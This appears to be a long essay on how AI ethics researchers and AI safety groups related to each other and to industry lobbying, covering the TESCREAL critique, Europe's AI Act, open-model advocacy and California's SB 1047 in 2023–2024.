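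The paper's argument is weaker for fear of AGI than for hope, though. Fear of an apocalypse is a reason to build AGI only for someone who also believes that it will be built anyway, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have believed. Yudkowsky does not accept that it has to be built. He thinks AGI built with current methods will almost certainly kill us and wants everyone to stop, and he has endorsed military strikes on rogue data centres as a last resort. The paper mentions his position, but his fear does not seem to justify building AGI in the way that Andreessen's hope does.

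### Systems with a defined job

Gebru and Torres also argue on engineering grounds that testers can check a system properly only if they know what it is for. A program that translates between two languages has a defined task, so its makers can measure how often it mistranslates medical instructions and warn people not to use it in hospitals. AGI is supposed to do anything, and its builders disagree about what it is. OpenAI defines it by economically valuable work, and others define it by the abilities of an educated person. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks and to develop safety procedures for each.

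Their evidence includes Galactica, the research assistant that Meta withdrew after three days, and Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages. Lesan's chief technology officer said investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the big companies' models performed poorly in those languages at the time. On this account, the pursuit of AGI was taking money from the kind of systems the authors wanted people to build.

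This argument doesn't depend on eugenics or on who funded whom. A safety researcher could accept all of it, since one of the main reasons for safety research is that it is hard to know what a general system will do. But the argument has limits, because developers can test a general model for particular dangers even if they can't foresee every use. A defined task also doesn't make a system harmless. Face recognition has a defined task, and Gebru herself cited people falsely accused of crimes because of it.

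Gebru wanted more than narrow systems. When a listener at the Truthdig event asked which policies to support instead of a pause, she answered that governments should deal with labour and data first. She talked about exploited data workers, companies that use artists' work without permission, and machine-written text polluting the supply of information. She also objected to the use of AI against refugees at borders. Her answer was close to what AI Now had asked for, and it shows that researchers could refuse both camps and still support regulation.

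### Turning down both offers

The paper closes with advice about what to build, from which its position on allies can be inferred fairly directly. An executive who agrees that extinction is a fantasy still intends to build the system the authors oppose, so his agreement doesn't help them. A safety group might offer to help pass a law that would slow the labs, but according to Torres, its members want the same system later and will rejoin the race once they believe they can control it. Their help is therefore suspect even when they are demanding something good.

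Gebru came close to this conclusion herself on 1 April 2024, as a guest on the podcast that Bender presents with Alex Hanna, a sociologist and DAIR's director of research. Bender was away. Hanna and Gebru opened with an April Fool's joke that the show was going "all in on AI safety", then spent most of the hour mocking Andreessen's manifesto, even though he had named existential risk as an enemy and might have seemed an ally to an ethics researcher looking for one against the doomers. Gebru compared his dispute with them to infighting "in a family that I just don't want to be close to", and expected the two sides to make up at a party and "shake hands over a couple of million dollars".

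Gebru and Hanna did notice differences among these related ideologies. Gebru took Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder as the longtermist idea that it is wrong to prevent future people from existing. Hanna thought his argument was slightly different, because he meant deaths that AI could soon prevent. Gebru settled on calling it a cousin of the longtermist idea.

Bender and Hanna took the argument to a wider audience in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. They discuss "doomers" and "boosters" together, as people who share an inflated idea of what AI is and will become. In their view, a warning about superintelligence works as an advertisement for the companies that say they are building it. Although the title suggests deceit, the argument does not depend on the doomers being insincere.

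These are the positions of individuals, and DAIR's own position is less definite. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the institute's website, calls the work "our paper" and quotes Torres's judgement that effective altruists and accelerationists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". This strongly suggests that the institute accepts that judgement, but the page contains no rule about whom DAIR's staff may work with.

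### Shared premises, opposite demands

Ozy Brennan replied to the theory in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. Brennan grants that the acronym is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything that matters in AI policy, but their quarrel makes sense only because both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

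Brennan accuses Torres of confusing the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Nobody could predict a senator's vote on taxes from her belief in elections, and an effective altruist may likewise worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the stars. Brennan adds that the dispute over priorities is mostly about facts. People who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, whatever either group thinks about distant generations.

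Gebru and Torres had anticipated part of this. In a passage Jaiswal quotes, they concede that some people pursue AGI without holding any of these views, but maintain that the ideologies still drive the race. At the Truthdig event, Torres also distinguished longtermism from long-term thinking, which Torres claimed to be passionate about. These answers protect the paper from the charge that it treats every AI engineer as a believer, but they also make the paper harder to use against a particular ally, because someone has to check what that ally believes.

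Brennan acknowledges dealing mostly with Torres's own essays. Much of the reply is an attack on Torres's hostility to economic growth, which has little to do with whether ethics researchers should work with safety groups. Brennan does not answer the argument about testing and says little about who paid for the labs. But Brennan mentions in passing that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres and Yudkowsky therefore agree on the most important policy question between them, though they disagree about what a good future would look like. Yudkowsky and Andreessen have similar hopes for the distant future but make opposite demands now, so a person's vision of utopia is evidently a poor guide to which laws they will support.

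Häggström objects to the method, which he calls "grievance archaeology". He says Gebru and Torres spend page after page digging up links between today's movements and discredited ideas, and that this helps nobody. He quotes an interview in which Torres, asked what humanity should do next, replied that little remained except "pointing the finger at who the responsible parties are". Häggström prefers the advice of the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in December 2022 that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want to be killed by it "need to get on the same side right away". Alexander's reason was that the companies cannot control their systems, and neither group will get what it wants until they can.

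Besides conceding ground to Torres on the behaviour of the lab leaders, Häggström admits that talk of slowing AI down was close to taboo among safety researchers until about the end of 2022, because they were afraid of looking like Luddites. An ethics researcher could reasonably hesitate to rely on such a recent change of mind. But the change also counts against judging safety researchers by their intellectual origins, since their views on policy changed while those origins stayed the same.

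Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are even harder to fit into the theory. In May 2023, according to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023), Gebru tweeted that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle. Two months later, at the Truthdig event, she said he originally "was not in that bundle" and had gone into "full-blown Doomer mode" after talking to Max Tegmark. She said Hinton had not been in it either, and connected him to it through his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

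If so, the two most famous scientists warning about extinction do not share the intellectual ancestry that is supposed to discredit the warning. Gebru treats them as converts, which is coherent. But if a scientist can join the bundle just by coming to believe that AI might kill us, then calling him a member only restates that belief. It does not show whether he wants AGI built or would support a law to protect data workers.

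### Fourteen missing words

Häggström's most specific charge is that the TESCREAL paper maliciously cuts short a quotation from Hinton. *Rolling Stone* had asked Hinton whether he stood by his CNN remark that Gebru's concerns were less serious than his own. He answered that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing us is "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Häggström says the paper stops quoting there.

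The magazine article confirms that Hinton's sentence continued, ending "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Without those words, a reader would not know that he had called for urgent action on the harms Gebru studies. The authors should have kept them, because their paper argues that people use warnings about extinction to avoid responsibility for present harms.

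Still, the cut does not reverse Hinton's meaning. He did rank takeover above discrimination, and the *Rolling Stone* writer, who printed the whole sentence, also took it to mean that he worried more about a hypothetical than about the present. The omission alone does not show malice either. Gebru had already paraphrased Hinton loosely at the Truthdig event, where she said he had called her concerns "minuscule" compared with his, although his words on CNN were milder.

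The paper had better evidence for its claim in Tegmark's reply to a question about present harms such as biometric surveillance. He said that once we are all extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter", as Globaia quotes him from the paper. That reply could give an ethics researcher a reason to be wary of the Future of Life Institute that doesn't depend on Julian Huxley.

### From common origins to common policy

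The inference that groups with common origins will favor common policies is soundest for the companies. The founders and investors behind OpenAI and Anthropic talked about catastrophe while paying for the work they said might cause it, so a lab's concern about extinction is poor evidence that it will accept limits. The inference also holds to some extent for safety researchers who eventually want AGI. Bostrom warned that doom was the default outcome of a misaligned AGI, but still thought people should build an aligned one. Anyone who agrees with him will support a pause only until the control problem looks solved, so an ethics researcher who objects to AGI itself should expect to lose that ally sooner or later.

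The theory is weaker when applied to executives like Nick Clegg and Andrew Ng, whose case against the new rules did not rest on digital immortality or the colonisation of space. Clegg wanted governments to use legislation sparingly, which was reason enough for a researcher who wanted binding law to reject his support. The theory could even mislead a researcher who learned from it to watch for cosmic language like Andreessen's, because Clegg talked about elections instead.

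The inference does not hold when groups are deciding whether to support a particular law together. A duty to disclose training data, for instance, would bind a company whatever the law's supporters believe about the far future, and an ally who plans to leave in five years can still help to pass it now. The main danger is that a safety group will trade away the provisions on labour or discrimination to save the ones on catastrophe. Ethics researchers can judge that risk by watching how the group negotiates, and they can withdraw if it starts to bargain with their demands.

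## Warnings of co-optation over Europe's AI Act and open models

In 2023 Gebru was less selective about her co-signers than her theory might suggest. In April, three months before the Truthdig event, she and Hanna signed a policy brief about the European Union's AI Act. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence extinction statement the following month, also signed the brief. That autumn, at least four other signers of the brief signed a statement in favour of open AI models, alongside Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and an investor from Marc Andreessen's firm.

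Everyone who signed the brief was asking for the same specific legal duties, while the statement was vague enough for people who wanted opposite laws to sign it.

### The April brief

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI according to its use. A company whose software screened job applicants or judged borrowers would face strict duties. A general-purpose model can be adapted to many uses, so the draft placed almost no duties on its developer. The member states later proposed some duties for these developers but left the details to the Commission. Their proposal also exempted any developer that ruled out all high-risk uses in the model's instructions, unless the developer had good reason to expect misuse.

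In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023), Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues asked lawmakers to close both gaps by defining general-purpose AI broadly, holding developers responsible for their data and design choices, and rejecting the disclaimer. They also warned against narrow tests that would turn oversight into a "superficial checkbox exercise".

These warnings rested on the claim that harm can begin in the model itself. Before any customer uses it, a language model may have learned to produce hate speech, or memorised phone numbers and medical documents from its training data. Those faults will remain whether the customer builds a poetry generator or a hiring tool. Customers usually lack both the access and the money to fix them, which also weakens Ng's comparison of models to electric motors. If the law applies only to the customer, the developer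 profits from the model without being legally accountable for it.

Gebru and her co-authors did not want lawmakers to write rules for chatbots just because chatbots were in the news. Their definition would also cover an ordinary statistical model that a government adapts to allocate welfare benefits. They did not mention extinction. According to the Mozilla Foundation, its president, Mark Surman, credited Gebru at the launch with the point that people should focus on regulation "rather than being distracted by hype". He was using the distraction critique to argue for binding rules, as AI Now had done that same month.

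Sixty-three people and nine institutions signed the brief. The institutions included AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society and the Mozilla Foundation, so its demands were their formal positions and not just the opinions of their staff. The individual signers included Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, but also Hendrycks, David Krueger and six people from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Häggström, who later criticized Gebru, also signed.

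No safety organisation signed as an institution, so DAIR had endorsed the same text as safety researchers without making any agreement with their employers. This is still hard to reconcile with the TESCREAL paper, whose argument implies distrust of safety researchers. One possible explanation is that signing alongside them carried little risk, because researchers from AI Now and DAIR had led the drafting and co-signers could not negotiate away demands that were already published.

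### The Future of Life Institute's campaign

The Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter Gebru had attacked only weeks before, was asking for much the same coverage and had started earlier. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed amendments in May 2022. That October, the institute and nine other groups, including the digital-rights organisations Access Now and European Digital Rights, wrote to the European Parliament. In the Future of Life Institute's *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), they argued entirely from present harms, and an ethics researcher could have agreed with all of it. They wrote that general-purpose systems had already spread extremist content, encouraged self-harm, shown bias against Muslims and revealed personal data.

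The following summer, the institute took a position close to the April brief on the main points. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, preferred the member states' broad definition, as Gebru and her co-authors had, and wanted to stop developers from escaping their duties with a disclaimer. They cited discrimination against disadvantaged communities, but also the danger that AI would make chemical and biological weapons cheaper to develop, which the brief had not mentioned. They wanted outside assessors to check every general-purpose system and developers to check how their customers used it. The April signers were warier about testing because they thought no settled method yet captured the full range of harms.

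There is no evidence that the two groups coordinated. AI Now and DAIR did not sign the October letter, and nobody from the Future of Life Institute signed the April brief. But the groups had acquaintances in common. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, signed the October letter as an organisation, and four of its people signed the brief as individuals. Access Now also signed the letter, and one of its staff signed the brief. Each side therefore probably knew what the other wanted. The missing signatures do not show that either side refused to work with the other, since they may never have been asked to sign.

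### What happened in Brussels

Their opponents mainly argued, as Clegg and Ng did, for regulating applications and not models. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that rules should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). OpenAI had said the same just before it released ChatGPT. The observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials had reported for 2023, of which 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics.

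In June LeCun and executives from many companies signed an open letter against the draft rules, the Lincoln Daily News reported. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was by then advising Mistral, a new Paris company that builds AI models, was one of the people behind the letter. The letter warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" and a widening productivity gap with the United States.

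By November the governments of France, Germany and Italy had sided with the companies. They wanted developers of the largest models to follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first for breaking them, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Their joint paper said the risk lay in how AI systems are applied "rather than in the technology itself", according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, thought the motive was to protect local companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued with O on X about whether a former minister should be lobbying on his old subject.

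In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute answered the three governments with the April brief's reasoning. If the training data are biased, it wrote, the model will discriminate more "irrespective of what product developers do". It added that few other products can give people instructions for making weapons or spreading pathogens. The Mozilla Foundation proposed a compromise that month. The biggest models would face the strictest binding duties, and small companies and research nonprofits could ask for exemptions when they released open models. The foundation rejected self-regulation because voluntary commitments had repeatedly failed.

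Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that they deleted most of the binding duties that Parliament had proposed for general-purpose AI, including checks on fundamental rights. Transparency rules survived, with heavier duties only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. According to the observatory, GPT-4 was the only model above that threshold at the time. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable".

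The observatory campaigns against lobbyists, so it has some reason to stress how much the lobbyists won. Even by its account, developers ended up with duties that weren't in the 2021 draft. But the deal suited safety researchers better than ethics researchers, because it put the heaviest duties on the most powerful models and dropped the checks on fundamental rights, which were closest to the harms AI Now and DAIR cared about.

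An ethics researcher might fear this outcome from an alliance with a safety group, but there is no sign that a safety group negotiated for it. The Future of Life Institute had asked for the duties to cover all general-purpose systems, and the observatory blames the start-ups and the governments that backed them. The distraction critique also seems to have had little influence. In these accounts, the companies and governments mostly cited competitiveness, the cost of compliance and the idea that risk lies in applications. If anything, the observatory thought talk of extinction had helped the companies by getting them meetings with politicians while "distracting from the harms AI is already causing".

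### Signing beside Meta and Mistral

Meanwhile, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Safety researchers had been warning that anyone can strip the safeguards from a model once its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are free to download. The signers accepted that people could abuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones. They called the idea that only tight corporate control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

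They argued that openness lets independent researchers study what AI can do and what harm it causes, helps regulators and the public hold large systems to account, and makes it easier for new companies to enter the market. They also warned that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" could concentrate power.

Among the first 82 names were several prominent ethics researchers:

- Amba Kak of AI Now
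- Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems
- Abeba Birhane, a Mozilla fellow
- Joy Buolamwini, known for her work on racial and gender bias in face recognition
- Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson

They signed alongside LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Ng, three people from Mistral (including Mensch and O), Anjney Midha of Andreessen's firm, and Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister. Kak is listed with "AI Now", but the signatories are individuals, so her signature is weaker evidence of the institute's position than its own signature on the April brief.

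The signers gave no personal reasons on the statement, so only the three shared reasons can safely be attributed to them. The first two are typical concerns of ethics researchers. Raji's work, for instance, depends on outsiders being able to examine a system. The third is an argument that would appeal to start-up investors.

Kak, Narayanan, Birhane and Surman had also signed the April brief asking the EU to impose duties on model developers. By autumn they had signed the statement alongside executives who were lobbying against those duties. This does not necessarily mean that any of them had changed their minds. The signers name no law and do not specify which kind of regulation they oppose. Their criticism could apply to licences that only Google and OpenAI could afford, or to the AI Act's rules for Mistral. They also say that they hold "different views on how open source AI should be managed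 and released".

The later actions of other signers and their organisations support the more charitable reading. Paul Keller of Open Future, a think tank that promotes openness online, signed the statement, and Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* then opposed the three governments' plan. Mozilla had also asked for binding rules. In August, in the Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), Maximilian Gahntz told the EU's negotiators that duties for developers and the ban on disclaimers "should not be up for negotiation". He asked for lighter obligations on open-source developers but added in a footnote that Mozilla did not want an exemption for its own commercial work.

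Nevertheless, the statement let the executives show that respected critics of the industry agreed with them about openness, without having to accept any of the rules those critics wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory's account of Mistral's lobbying does not mention the statement, so it is unclear whether anyone used it this way in Brussels. Adding a sentence in favour of binding rules for large developers would have tested whether Mensch and O would still sign.

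### "Open (For Business)"

Two of Kak's colleagues, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, had already given reasons to be wary in *Open (For Business)*, a paper they published in August 2023 with David Gray Widder, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. They observed that open AI had no agreed definition and that companies applied the term to very different things, often as "aspiration or marketing". Meta's Llama 2 was the most discussed example that summer. Meta called its licence open source, but the organisation that maintains the definition of open source rejected the label, as Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023) recounts.

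The more important argument is about resources. Open-source software is reputed to spread power because a programmer with a laptop can take the code, change it and compete with the original. Widder and his co-authors think people are wrong to expect the same of AI. A large model also requires data, the labour of people who prepare it, and a great deal of computing power. These are "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies", in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023). Someone who downloads Llama 2 has a finished model but not the means to build the next one, and may have to rent computers from one of those same companies to run it at any scale.

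A company can therefore give a model away and keep its market position. It may strengthen that position if outside developers improve the model for free and come to depend on the company's tools. Releasing the model also gives the company an argument against regulation, because a rule that burdens its model now seems to burden volunteers and universities too.

Trade groups had used this argument before the paper appeared. In September 2022, ten European software industry associations asked the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the AI Act, arguing partly that covering it would "severely impact open-source development", according to Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022). An exemption for open-source developers would have met that concern, but the associations asked for one that would also cover closed models, including those of the largest companies.

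But the objection does not come only from large companies and groups acting for them. Research institutions and small developers also made it in a letter to Parliament hosted by LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets for training AI, and they said they supported oversight. In a March 2024 letter to the US government, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, urged "great caution" about regulating the release of open models (Mozilla, 2024). Opponents of California's SB 1047 made similar objections later that year.

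The paper most weakens the third reason in Mozilla's statement, that openness lets new companies in. Mistral, for example, presented itself as a European challenger to the American giants, but in February 2024 it announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and distribute its models. The paper weakens the other two reasons much less, because a researcher can look for bias in a downloaded model whoever owns the data centres, and Widder and his co-authors do not deny that openness can make systems easier to examine.

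So Kak could sign the statement and Myers West and Whittaker could write the paper without contradicting each other. They disagreed less about openness than about the value of endorsing it in general terms. Mozilla displays the names of only 82 of the 1,821 signers, so the absence of Myers West, Whittaker and Gebru from that list doesn't show that they refused to sign.

Advocates of openness took the criticism fairly well. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024) agreed that openness alone is no "magic bullet", shared the concern about "open washing", and reported that the think tank had invited Widder, Whittaker and West to discuss the problem with its community. Their revised paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in November 2024, pointed out that powerful actors were using the term misleadingly, some to present open AI as good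 for innovation and democracy and others to present it as a danger to safety. An argument against Meta's use of "open" therefore does not support its rivals' closed models.

### Which words the critics thought companies had taken

Ethics researchers and their allies more often worried about the word "safety". Chen, Gebru and Torres all complained about how others used it. In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, gave the fullest account of how the word could mislead. Deepak P imagines a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons tied to her race or gender. The software has not crashed and nobody has hacked it, so it could pass a safety test that looks only for malfunctions and attacks. She would have to prove the discrimination herself, and she cannot do that if the system gives no reasons.

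He concludes that safety without transparency could give harmful AI a "veneer of safety". To prevent this, companies might have to reveal their code and training data, the goals they set for the system, or the reasons for each decision. The American executive order of 2023 only required developers to share safety results with the government.

His example is convincing, but his claim that this notion of safety had already influenced the AI Act is not. He points out that the 2021 draft referred to the safety of "natural persons", meaning human beings, whereas a press release about the December 2023 deal referred to ensuring that "AI in Europe is safe". But the same sentence of the press release also promises respect for fundamental rights and democracy. The lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha explains the negotiators' deletions much better.

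Days before the deal, Jascha Bareis's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) called the three governments' plan "regulation-washing". It argued that companies had for years published lofty ethical principles to escape legal regulation, and that a code of conduct with no outside checks or penalties would let them do it again. This is co-optation in the full sense, because the companies use the critics' language of ethics without their demand for enforcement.

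None of these writers warned that companies were also co-opting talk of present harms. That is only weak evidence that nobody had noticed, since each was writing about a different word. Something close to it did happen in the debate over the AI Act, because companies that wanted only applications to be regulated could sound as if they shared the ethics researchers' concerns. The April brief answered the companies' argument by explaining why a customer cannot repair a biased model, but it did not accuse Microsoft or OpenAI of borrowing from the researchers who wrote it.

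## Ethics researchers and California's SB 1047 in 2024

Researchers at AI Now and DAIR led the drafting of the brief on Europe's AI Act, and safety researchers then signed it. The roles were reversed with California's SB 1047. A safety group co-sponsored the bill, which dealt only with catastrophes, and ethics researchers had to decide whether to support a law that left out nearly everything they studied. Several opponents cited this omission as a reason to reject the bill, though they did not all want the same alternative.

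### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Legislators amended it ten times before it reached the governor, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

SB 1047 applied only to very large models. An analysis of the June version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defines a "covered model" as one that takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Versions of such a model retrained at great expense also counted. Encode Justice, another sponsor, said that no model this large was yet public. The bill would not have covered the simple statistical models that the European brief had proposed to cover or, if Encode Justice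 was right, any chatbot then on the market.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol that named the tests it would run. Before releasing the model, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", add safeguards, and hold it back if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill defined critical harms as:

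- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that by itself does what would be a serious crime for a person
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

Developers would also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, pass an outside audit. The bill protected employees who reported dangers and included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

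The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. A court could order a company to shut down or delete a model, but only if the model had done harm or posed an imminent threat. A new Frontier Model Division would review developers' annual certificates and accredit the auditors.

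Legislators weakened the bill's enforcement provisions in August. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, wrote that the changes broke his heart, and quoted the technology ethicist Carissa Véliz's summary of them. According to Véliz, the attorney general would no longer be able to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened. Companies would no longer have to certify their testing under penalty of perjury or give "reasonable assurance" about safety, and the bill would no longer create a new agency. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still mentions a Board of Frontier Models, so Véliz probably meant the division under it. Anthropic had asked for that division to be removed. After the amendments, it wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its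 costs".

Both houses passed the bill by wide margins in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

### What the industry said against it

Companies mostly made economic arguments against the bill. Meta told lawmakers that it would deter innovation, and more than 130 start-up founders joined the investment firm Y Combinator in warning that it could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Opponents also said that developers would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that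 opponents repeatedly misdescribed the bill, including who would have to comply and when a developer needed to be able to shut a model down.

OpenAI and Google wrote letters against the bill, although Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction in 2023. Lazar and his co-authors had accused such signatories of proposing rules that would cement their own power. SB 1047 would have applied almost only to the largest companies, and most of them fought it. Their opposition counts against the idea that they were spreading fear of catastrophe in order to be regulated, but it fits the suspicion that some executives signed because the statement committed them to nothing.

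Trade groups said less about present harms than one might expect. The Chamber of Progress, which represents technology companies, wrote in a letter that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), quotes the letter at length. In the quoted passages, the group also argues that the bill would entrench the biggest developers, but it names no existing harm to regulate instead. Its objection was that the danger was imaginary, which is only part of the distraction critique. The committee's staff replied that industry leaders had themselves called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority.

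Andrew Ng came closer to the full critique, and he at least named a rule he would accept. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quotes him as saying he would "love to see regulations" against non-consensual deepfake pornography. He had told the Senate much the same in 2023. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI start-up, wanted lawmakers to talk about autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and scammers who clone the voice of somebody's mother.

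### Lofgren's letter

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the fullest version of the argument. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that his bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She said it largely ignored demonstrable risks, including discrimination, misinformation, non-consensual deepfakes, job losses and environmental damage.

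She was right about the bill's text, which did not require anyone to test a model for bias. But she asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, which would have done nothing about bias either. The distraction critique was only one of her reasons. She also thought the science of testing was too young to support legal duties, because the federal guidance developers were supposed to follow did not exist yet, and she feared the bill would harm open models. Neither of these objections depended on whether the bill covered discrimination.

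Lofgren cited a paper on open models to support her claim that there was little evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Its first author was Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author. This is a firmer link between the critics and the opponents of regulation than anything from 2023, but it is still narrow, because she used the paper to play down catastrophe and probably knew about deepfakes without Kapoor's work.

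Within days, the California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, reprinted the sentence about discrimination and deepfakes from her letter in an article against the bill. The chamber's own objections were to liability, vague standards, the burden on open-source developers and the new regulator. It openly borrowed her argument, but she was a member of Congress, not an ethics researcher.

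Lofgren seems to have meant what she wrote. She supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, which someone just looking for an excuse to oppose the bill would have had no reason to praise. In a letter to the speaker of the state assembly, also published by the House Science Committee Democrats, members of Congress said they had helped write a 2020 law on AI that "focused heavily on the sociotechnical risks". Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley, also opposed SB 1047. In a statement reprinted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, he said he had been pushing for rules to protect workers and address misinformation, deepfakes and inequality. Both had local companies to consider, and Lofgren warned that some might leave the state, but she could worry about jobs in her district and still believe that discrimination matters more than rogue AI.

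The academic opponents had different concerns. Researchers and students from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement that called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". They mainly feared losing the open models that they study. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made a similar case for universities and small companies in *Fortune*. She also had a commercial interest, because Andreessen's firm had invested in her start-up. These objections did not depend on the distraction critique, since the academics would have objected to a bill that made research harder whatever it said about deepfakes.

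### Wiener's reply

Wiener gave Lofgren two answers four days later. In the first, in Wiener (2024), *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he wrote that his bill did not focus on "Terminator" risks. The bill dealt with new pathogens and attacks on the power grid, which would be catastrophic "though not necessarily existential".

This is a fair reading of the definitions, since a cyberattack can do $500 million of damage without threatening human survival. But like Lofgren, some of the bill's supporters had connected it to extinction. The Center for AI Safety had quoted its own extinction statement when it explained why the law was necessary. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had praised the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction".

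His second answer was stronger. He wrote that California's legislature considers bills one at a time, while Congress often packs everything on a subject into one law. He listed nine other bills that the legislature was considering that session. One would require companies to assess the automated tools they use for important decisions, another would extend the crime of revenge porn to deepfakes, and several dealt with deceptive political material. About 30 AI bills were still under consideration, down from more than 50 at the start of the session. If attention were as scarce as the distraction critique assumes, legislators should have had trouble advancing so many other bills alongside SB 1047.

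Wiener added that some of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the bills on present harms. When an opponent of SB 1047 talks about discrimination, its position on those bills is the most useful test of whether it wants something done about the problem. But Wiener named no companies and was defending his own bill, so his remark is a reason to check each opponent's record and doesn't prove that any particular company opposed those bills.

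### The bill's supporters

The bill's three sponsors wanted different things. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group behind the extinction statement, warned that the next generation of models might have dangerous new abilities. By July its director, Dan Hendrycks, was calling the bill a matter of national security.

Encode Justice, a youth movement that campaigns for "safe and equitable AI", talked more about responsibility. Its vice president, Sunny Gandhi, told The Markup that technology companies were terrified of being held to the standards that apply to "pretty much all other products". Kak and Myers West had made the same point by comparing AI with food and medicine. In the opinion piece *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt*, Gandhi (2024) also rejected the idea that lawmakers had to choose between innovation and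 rules.

Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic policy group, was worried about market power and complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models. As it stood that spring, the bill would have required them to publish their prices and not to favour some customers over others, and CalCompute would have offered researchers an alternative. Widder, Myers West and Whittaker had made much the same complaint about computing power the summer before. These provisions were the only part of SB 1047 that took up a central concern of the ethics researchers, who were not responsible for their inclusion.

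In April, 38 other organisations supported the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Most were technology companies, investors or safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute. Only one was a union, a council of ironworkers. AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society, which had all endorsed the European brief as institutions, were not among the supporters.

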